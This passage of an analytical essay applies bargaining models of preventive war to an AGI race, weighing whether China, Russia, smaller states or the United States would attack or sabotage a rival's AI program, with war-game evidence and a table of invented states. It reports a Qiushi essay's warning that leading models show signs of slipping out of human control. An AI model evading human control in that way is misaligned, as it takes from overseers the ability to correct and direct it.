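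*Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes an exercise about cyberattacks on ports using AI agents. The attack caused only days of delay, and the players had trouble telling whether it was a signal or the start of a war. If attacks on data centers had similar results, the attacker would risk escalation to gain much less time than it needed.

The lagging state can also respond somewhere other than the leader's AI program. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. This is weaker evidence than if the Chinese team had ordered an invasion, because it reflects the moderator's judgment about how China would behave.

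MIRI's war games are more relevant, because players commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Players don't have to live with the consequences of a war, so they may take more risks than real leaders would. Even so, they often preferred attacks they could deny.

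## Which states have both the motive and the means

In the bargaining model, the attack condition depends on a state's present and future military strength, not its AI rank, so the state furthest behind in AI isn't necessarily the likeliest to attack. The table applies this condition to four invented states, with d at 0.9 and each side losing a tenth of the stakes in a war. With these values, attacking is certain to benefit a state when p1 − d·p2 is above 0.29.

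| State | Chance of winning now | Chance later | p1 − d·p2 | Value of fighting now | Best credible peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, about to become weak | 50% | 10% | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Already weak | 20% | 5% | 0.155 | 0.10 | 0.235 |
| Strong, with nuclear weapons that limit its decline | 50% | 45% | 0.095 | 0.40 | 0.595 |
| Dominant, about to lose its lead | 90% | 50% | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

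The weak state does better to wait, even though it is about to lose three-quarters of its chance of winning. With these costs, a state whose chance today is below 29 percent can't be certain that attacking is better than waiting, however steep its decline. If the leader can dictate terms, that threshold is 20 percent. The dominant state in the last row has the strongest case for attacking, although it may well be ahead in AI.

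These limits apply to general war. A state with little chance of winning a war could still sabotage a data center, provided it has a way to reach the program and some hope of escaping blame or surviving the response.

### Power and benefits

In his 1999 book *In the Shadow of Power*, Powell calls a state dissatisfied if it expects more from a war than its present share of the benefits. Suppose a state has an even chance of winning and would lose 0.10 from fighting whether it wins or not. It expects 0.40 from a war, so it would be dissatisfied with a share of 0.30 but satisfied with 0.45, even with the same army.

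In Powell's model, where each state is unsure how much the other is willing to suffer to win, war is least likely when the division of benefits roughly matches the division of power. Scholars had long argued over whether an even balance of power or one side's dominance was safer. In this model, either can be dangerous if the benefits don't match the division of power.

A new AI model might change the military balance within a few years, while borders, alliances and trade rules stayed as they were. The leader would then be the dissatisfied state, and would press for more than those arrangements gave it. But some governments are already dissatisfied for reasons unrelated to AI.

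### China

In 1996, during a crisis over Taiwan, the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area, and China could do little about it. China has since built a navy and missile force that make the same move far more dangerous. Taiwan still governs itself, so if Chinese leaders think they could now win a war there, they control less than they believe they could take by force. American progress in AI might persuade them that this local military advantage won't last.

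China's conventional strength is mostly regional, though. It can reach Taiwan and American bases in the western Pacific, but it has few non-nuclear weapons that could do heavy damage in Virginia or Tennessee. In the bargaining model, the winner takes what is in dispute and keeps it. That fits conquering an island much better than bombing a data center, so the preventive war that best fits the theory might not involve attacking the American AI program. China would seize Taiwan while it could, and rely on its nuclear weapons to deter a stronger United States from taking the island back.

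Even this case barely meets the condition. If American AI were about to cut China's chance of winning a war near Taiwan from 50 to 20 percent, the left side would be 0.32, just above the threshold. If each side's losses from war equaled 15 percent of the stakes instead of 10, the threshold would rise to about 0.39, and attacking would no longer be certain to leave China better off. Losses in a war over Taiwan would probably be much higher than 15 percent.

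China's best tool for attacking the American program itself is hacking. CSIS calls China the world's most prolific state hacker. For its Red Kraken exercise, it trained the AI agent that played Beijing on more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. In February 2024, American agencies reported that a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years. The agencies thought the group was preparing to disrupt those networks in a crisis. The sectors it had broken into included energy, which every data center depends on.

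China also has the best alternative to attacking of any lagging state, because it has so far stayed within months of the leader by quickly copying the leader's advances.

### Whether Beijing sees AGI as the prize

China's motive depends on what its leaders think AGI would do. Kyle Chan's testimony to Congress, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), says that China's leaders are not trying to achieve AGI. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, argues that the two countries are not converging on the same path to AI leadership. He objects to a July 2025 US action plan that treats AI as a race with one finish line and one winner.

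CNAS is less definite. It considers four interpretations of Chinese policy and concludes that the truth is a messy, changing mixture of them. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it doesn't guide AI work in China as it does in Silicon Valley, and perhaps never will.

Some people close to power in China take AGI seriously. *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI* is a translation of an article in the Chinese military's newspaper by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defense University, which trains the country's most senior commanders. Hu held the rank of major general and was chief designer of the military's first large-scale computer wargaming system. Their article shows that people who teach Chinese generals are paying attention to AGI, but it doesn't show that the leadership would fight over it.

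The strongest evidence of a Chinese motive is a November 2026 essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. The essay, "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?", warned that leading models already show signs of slipping out of human control and that an intelligence explosion could threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the LessWrong post "Trump on superintelligence", knew of no stronger language on the subject in a Chinese outlet of that standing.

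The essay removes one reason for thinking China would never attack, the belief that its establishment regards superintelligence as science fiction. But it describes the danger of AI that nobody controls, and that danger would also give China a reason to stop its own program and prefer an agreement covering both countries. The essay is weak evidence that Beijing fears what an American government would do with an AI it controlled.

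This evidence suggests that the leadership wants AI for its economy and has begun to worry about where the technology is going. It doesn't suggest that the leadership sees AI as a single decisive prize, which is the belief that would make a large attack look worthwhile. That belief could spread quickly after a frightening demonstration of AI.

### Russia

Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, since it can't otherwise compete. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* reports that Amazon invested $100 billion in 2025, Google $85 billion and Meta $72 billion. Together, the three companies spent more than Russia spends on its armed forces in a year.

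Russia has a weak motive for general war. It has more than 4,000 nuclear warheads in its military stockpile, compared with about 600 for China in early 2025. LawAI says Russia and the United States are the two countries certainly able to devastate the planet, and argues that the main strategic question is whether AGI breaks nuclear deterrence, not who builds it. If deterrence holds, Russia would lose little to American AI that it could protect by fighting, since its conventional forces are already much weaker than America's.

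If deterrence failed, Russia would lose nearly everything that makes it a great power. If its chance of winning a dispute with the United States fell from 30 percent to zero, the left side of the condition would be 0.30, barely above the threshold. It exceeds the threshold only because the example assumes a war that destroys a tenth of the stakes for each side, and a nuclear war would destroy far more.

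Sabotage, by contrast, would be worthwhile for Russia but not for China in the invented example of a quiet cyberattack. The attacker's expected loss was 0.025, much of it from lost trade and lost access to the leader's technology. Russia has already lost most of both through sanctions, so its expected loss drops to 0.009. An even chance of delaying the leader by one year was worth 0.020, which is more than Russia's expected loss but less than China's.

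However, a delay may be worth less to Russia. China could use the time to catch up, while Russia would mostly be postponing its decline. Russia might also help China into first place, and the two countries share a border of more than 4,000 kilometers. If slowing the United States prevented only half as large a fall in Russia's chances, the same delay would be worth 0.010, hardly more than the expected loss.

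Russia has the means and some practice. The American and British governments blamed its military for NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine around the world in 2017 and did about $10 billion of damage. Western officials also suspect Russian intelligence of sending the incendiary parcels that caught fire at shipping sites in Germany and Britain in 2024. NotPetya hit Russian companies too, which suggests Moscow might struggle to contain an attack on networks as connected as those of an AI company.

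A Russian attack would be especially dangerous if the United States blamed China for it. Washington expects sabotage from the state closest behind, and Russia would have no reason to correct the mistake.

### Smaller states

Most other countries that expect to lose from American AI are too weak to gain from a war over it. Many are also American allies or customers and would rather buy access to the AI.

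The exceptions are states that have a target within reach. Iran could not have bombed a data center in Texas, but it disabled Amazon's sites across the Gulf. As American companies build more of their computing capacity abroad, they put it closer to countries that could attack it. Such attacks would raise the leader's costs but do little damage to its overall program, because the largest training sites are still in the United States.

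Hacking lets small states attack targets they couldn't otherwise reach. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, and North Korea has nuclear weapons to discourage retaliation. After the United States began striking Iran in February 2026, the security company Palo Alto Networks reported that more than 60 hacking groups aligned with Tehran had mobilized, many of them using AI tools. Cheap AI hackers will help such groups break into the leader's systems. But a small state would have no use for the resulting delay, because it has no AI program of its own that could overtake the leader's.

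### If the United States fell behind

Of the states that could fall behind in AI, the United States would have the greatest means to attack the leader's program. China has far fewer chips, so it is unlikely to take the lead by building larger models. In a CNAS report, Jacob Stokes instead considers China taking the lead through a surprise breakthrough, perhaps drawing on its strength in robotics.

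The report divides the race into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the verge of it, one has it, and both have it. Stokes warns that the phases may blur if nobody can tell when AGI has arrived. His only recommendation on intervening to stop China is that the US government run an exercise.

Press coverage made the report sound more like a call to attack. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes the report on what the United States could do as a "laggard state", which includes sabotaging the leader's systems by infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Press accounts of the report describe military strikes as one option alongside diplomatic, espionage and cyber measures, but the report's list of recommendations doesn't include them. At an online event on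 September 3, 2026, Stokes added that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. So he wants the government to study a strike in advance but doesn't advise carrying one out.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called the idea extremely reckless. He warned of war between two nuclear powers over what Chinese data centers might or might not do. That objection applies to every preventive attack, but it is especially strong here because CNAS itself thinks AGI might not bring power.

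华侨网's *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese-language outlet based in Canada, repeats Hartung's charge of recklessness in its title. It accepts that a think tank doesn't make American policy, but argues that airing the idea increases hostility and that competition in technology is no reason for war. Although the commentary isn't an official Chinese response, a Chinese planner who read the same coverage could reasonably conclude that a program close to success should be hidden or hardened, which would make American intelligence on it worse.

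The United States could attack more easily than China could. It has conventional bombers and submarines that can reach the Chinese mainland, though Chinese air defenses are much stronger than those it met over Iran. Its officials may also be more likely to see AGI as decisive. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how people in American policy circles came to believe, after ChatGPT appeared, that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate for good.

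In a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots, participants who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive American response that would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. An American government that held the same view and then saw China pull ahead would resemble the first state in the table, which is very strong now but faces weakness later.

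CSIS argues for restraint on the grounds that even Chinese dominance in AI would not threaten the survival of a nuclear-armed United States. This applies Fearon's argument to the United States. Americans seem to accept that argument more readily when it is meant to reassure China.

### Attacking to stay ahead

Most of this debate concerns a state that attacks because it is behind. Burdette and Demelash, however, think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. They consider war unlikely in either case.

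Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, sets out:

- the kind of power shift that leaders expect
- how well different preventive strategies would work
- what those strategies would cost
- how inevitable leaders think conflict with the rival is

The last of these covers not only war but also the fear of a bad peace that Fearon describes, in which a stronger rival makes excessive demands. The risk of attack is highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages quickly, and expect both to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind has less reason to expect to be locked out.

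Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes from this that informing leaders about powerful AI could make them more likely to attack, yet keeping them uninformed is hard to defend. For people who want mutual sabotage to slow the race, Delaney recommends making China more aware of the dangers of superintelligence. This has the same problem, because greater awareness could lead Chinese leaders to hold back or to attack, depending on whether they thought an agreement was possible.

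The bargaining model helps explain why a monopoly on AGI could be more dangerous than a lag. A state that alone has AGI will become relatively weaker once its rival has it too. In the table, the dominant state's chance of winning falls by 40 percentage points, the same as the first state's. But the dominant state gains more by attacking (0.16 over the best credible peace, compared with 0.12) because it would give up a stronger position by waiting.

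The dominant state could also judge its rival's progress better than a lagging state can judge the leader's, and its target would be a smaller program with fewer spare chips. Its own AI might protect it from some retaliation. If the dominant state would lose only 0.03 from a war and its rival would lose 0.20, the threshold would be 0.31, still well below 0.45.

The nuclear record mostly fits this pattern. Israel (in 1981 and 2007) and the United States (in 2025) are both widely understood to have had nuclear weapons when they attacked countries that had none. Iran and Iraq also bombed each other's reactors during their war in the 1980s. The Soviet Union was behind in the late 1940s and had the strongest army in Europe, but it couldn't reach the American bomb factories and instead used spies and built its own bomb.

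The same record is also evidence against an American attack on China, because none of the states attacked could retaliate with nuclear weapons. If China's nuclear deterrent survived, even an American monopoly on AGI might raise the American chance of winning a dispute to only 55 percent, and that chance would fall to 50 percent once China caught up. The left side of the condition would then be 0.10, too low to make an attack rational.

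RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* adds that uncertainty about what AGI will do may make preventive action feel urgent, or may discourage leaders from taking a great risk against a danger they can't measure. The first state to have AGI would know more about its powers than anyone else, but it might not know whether they were enough to protect it from China's missiles, and a seven-month lead would give it about seven months to find out.
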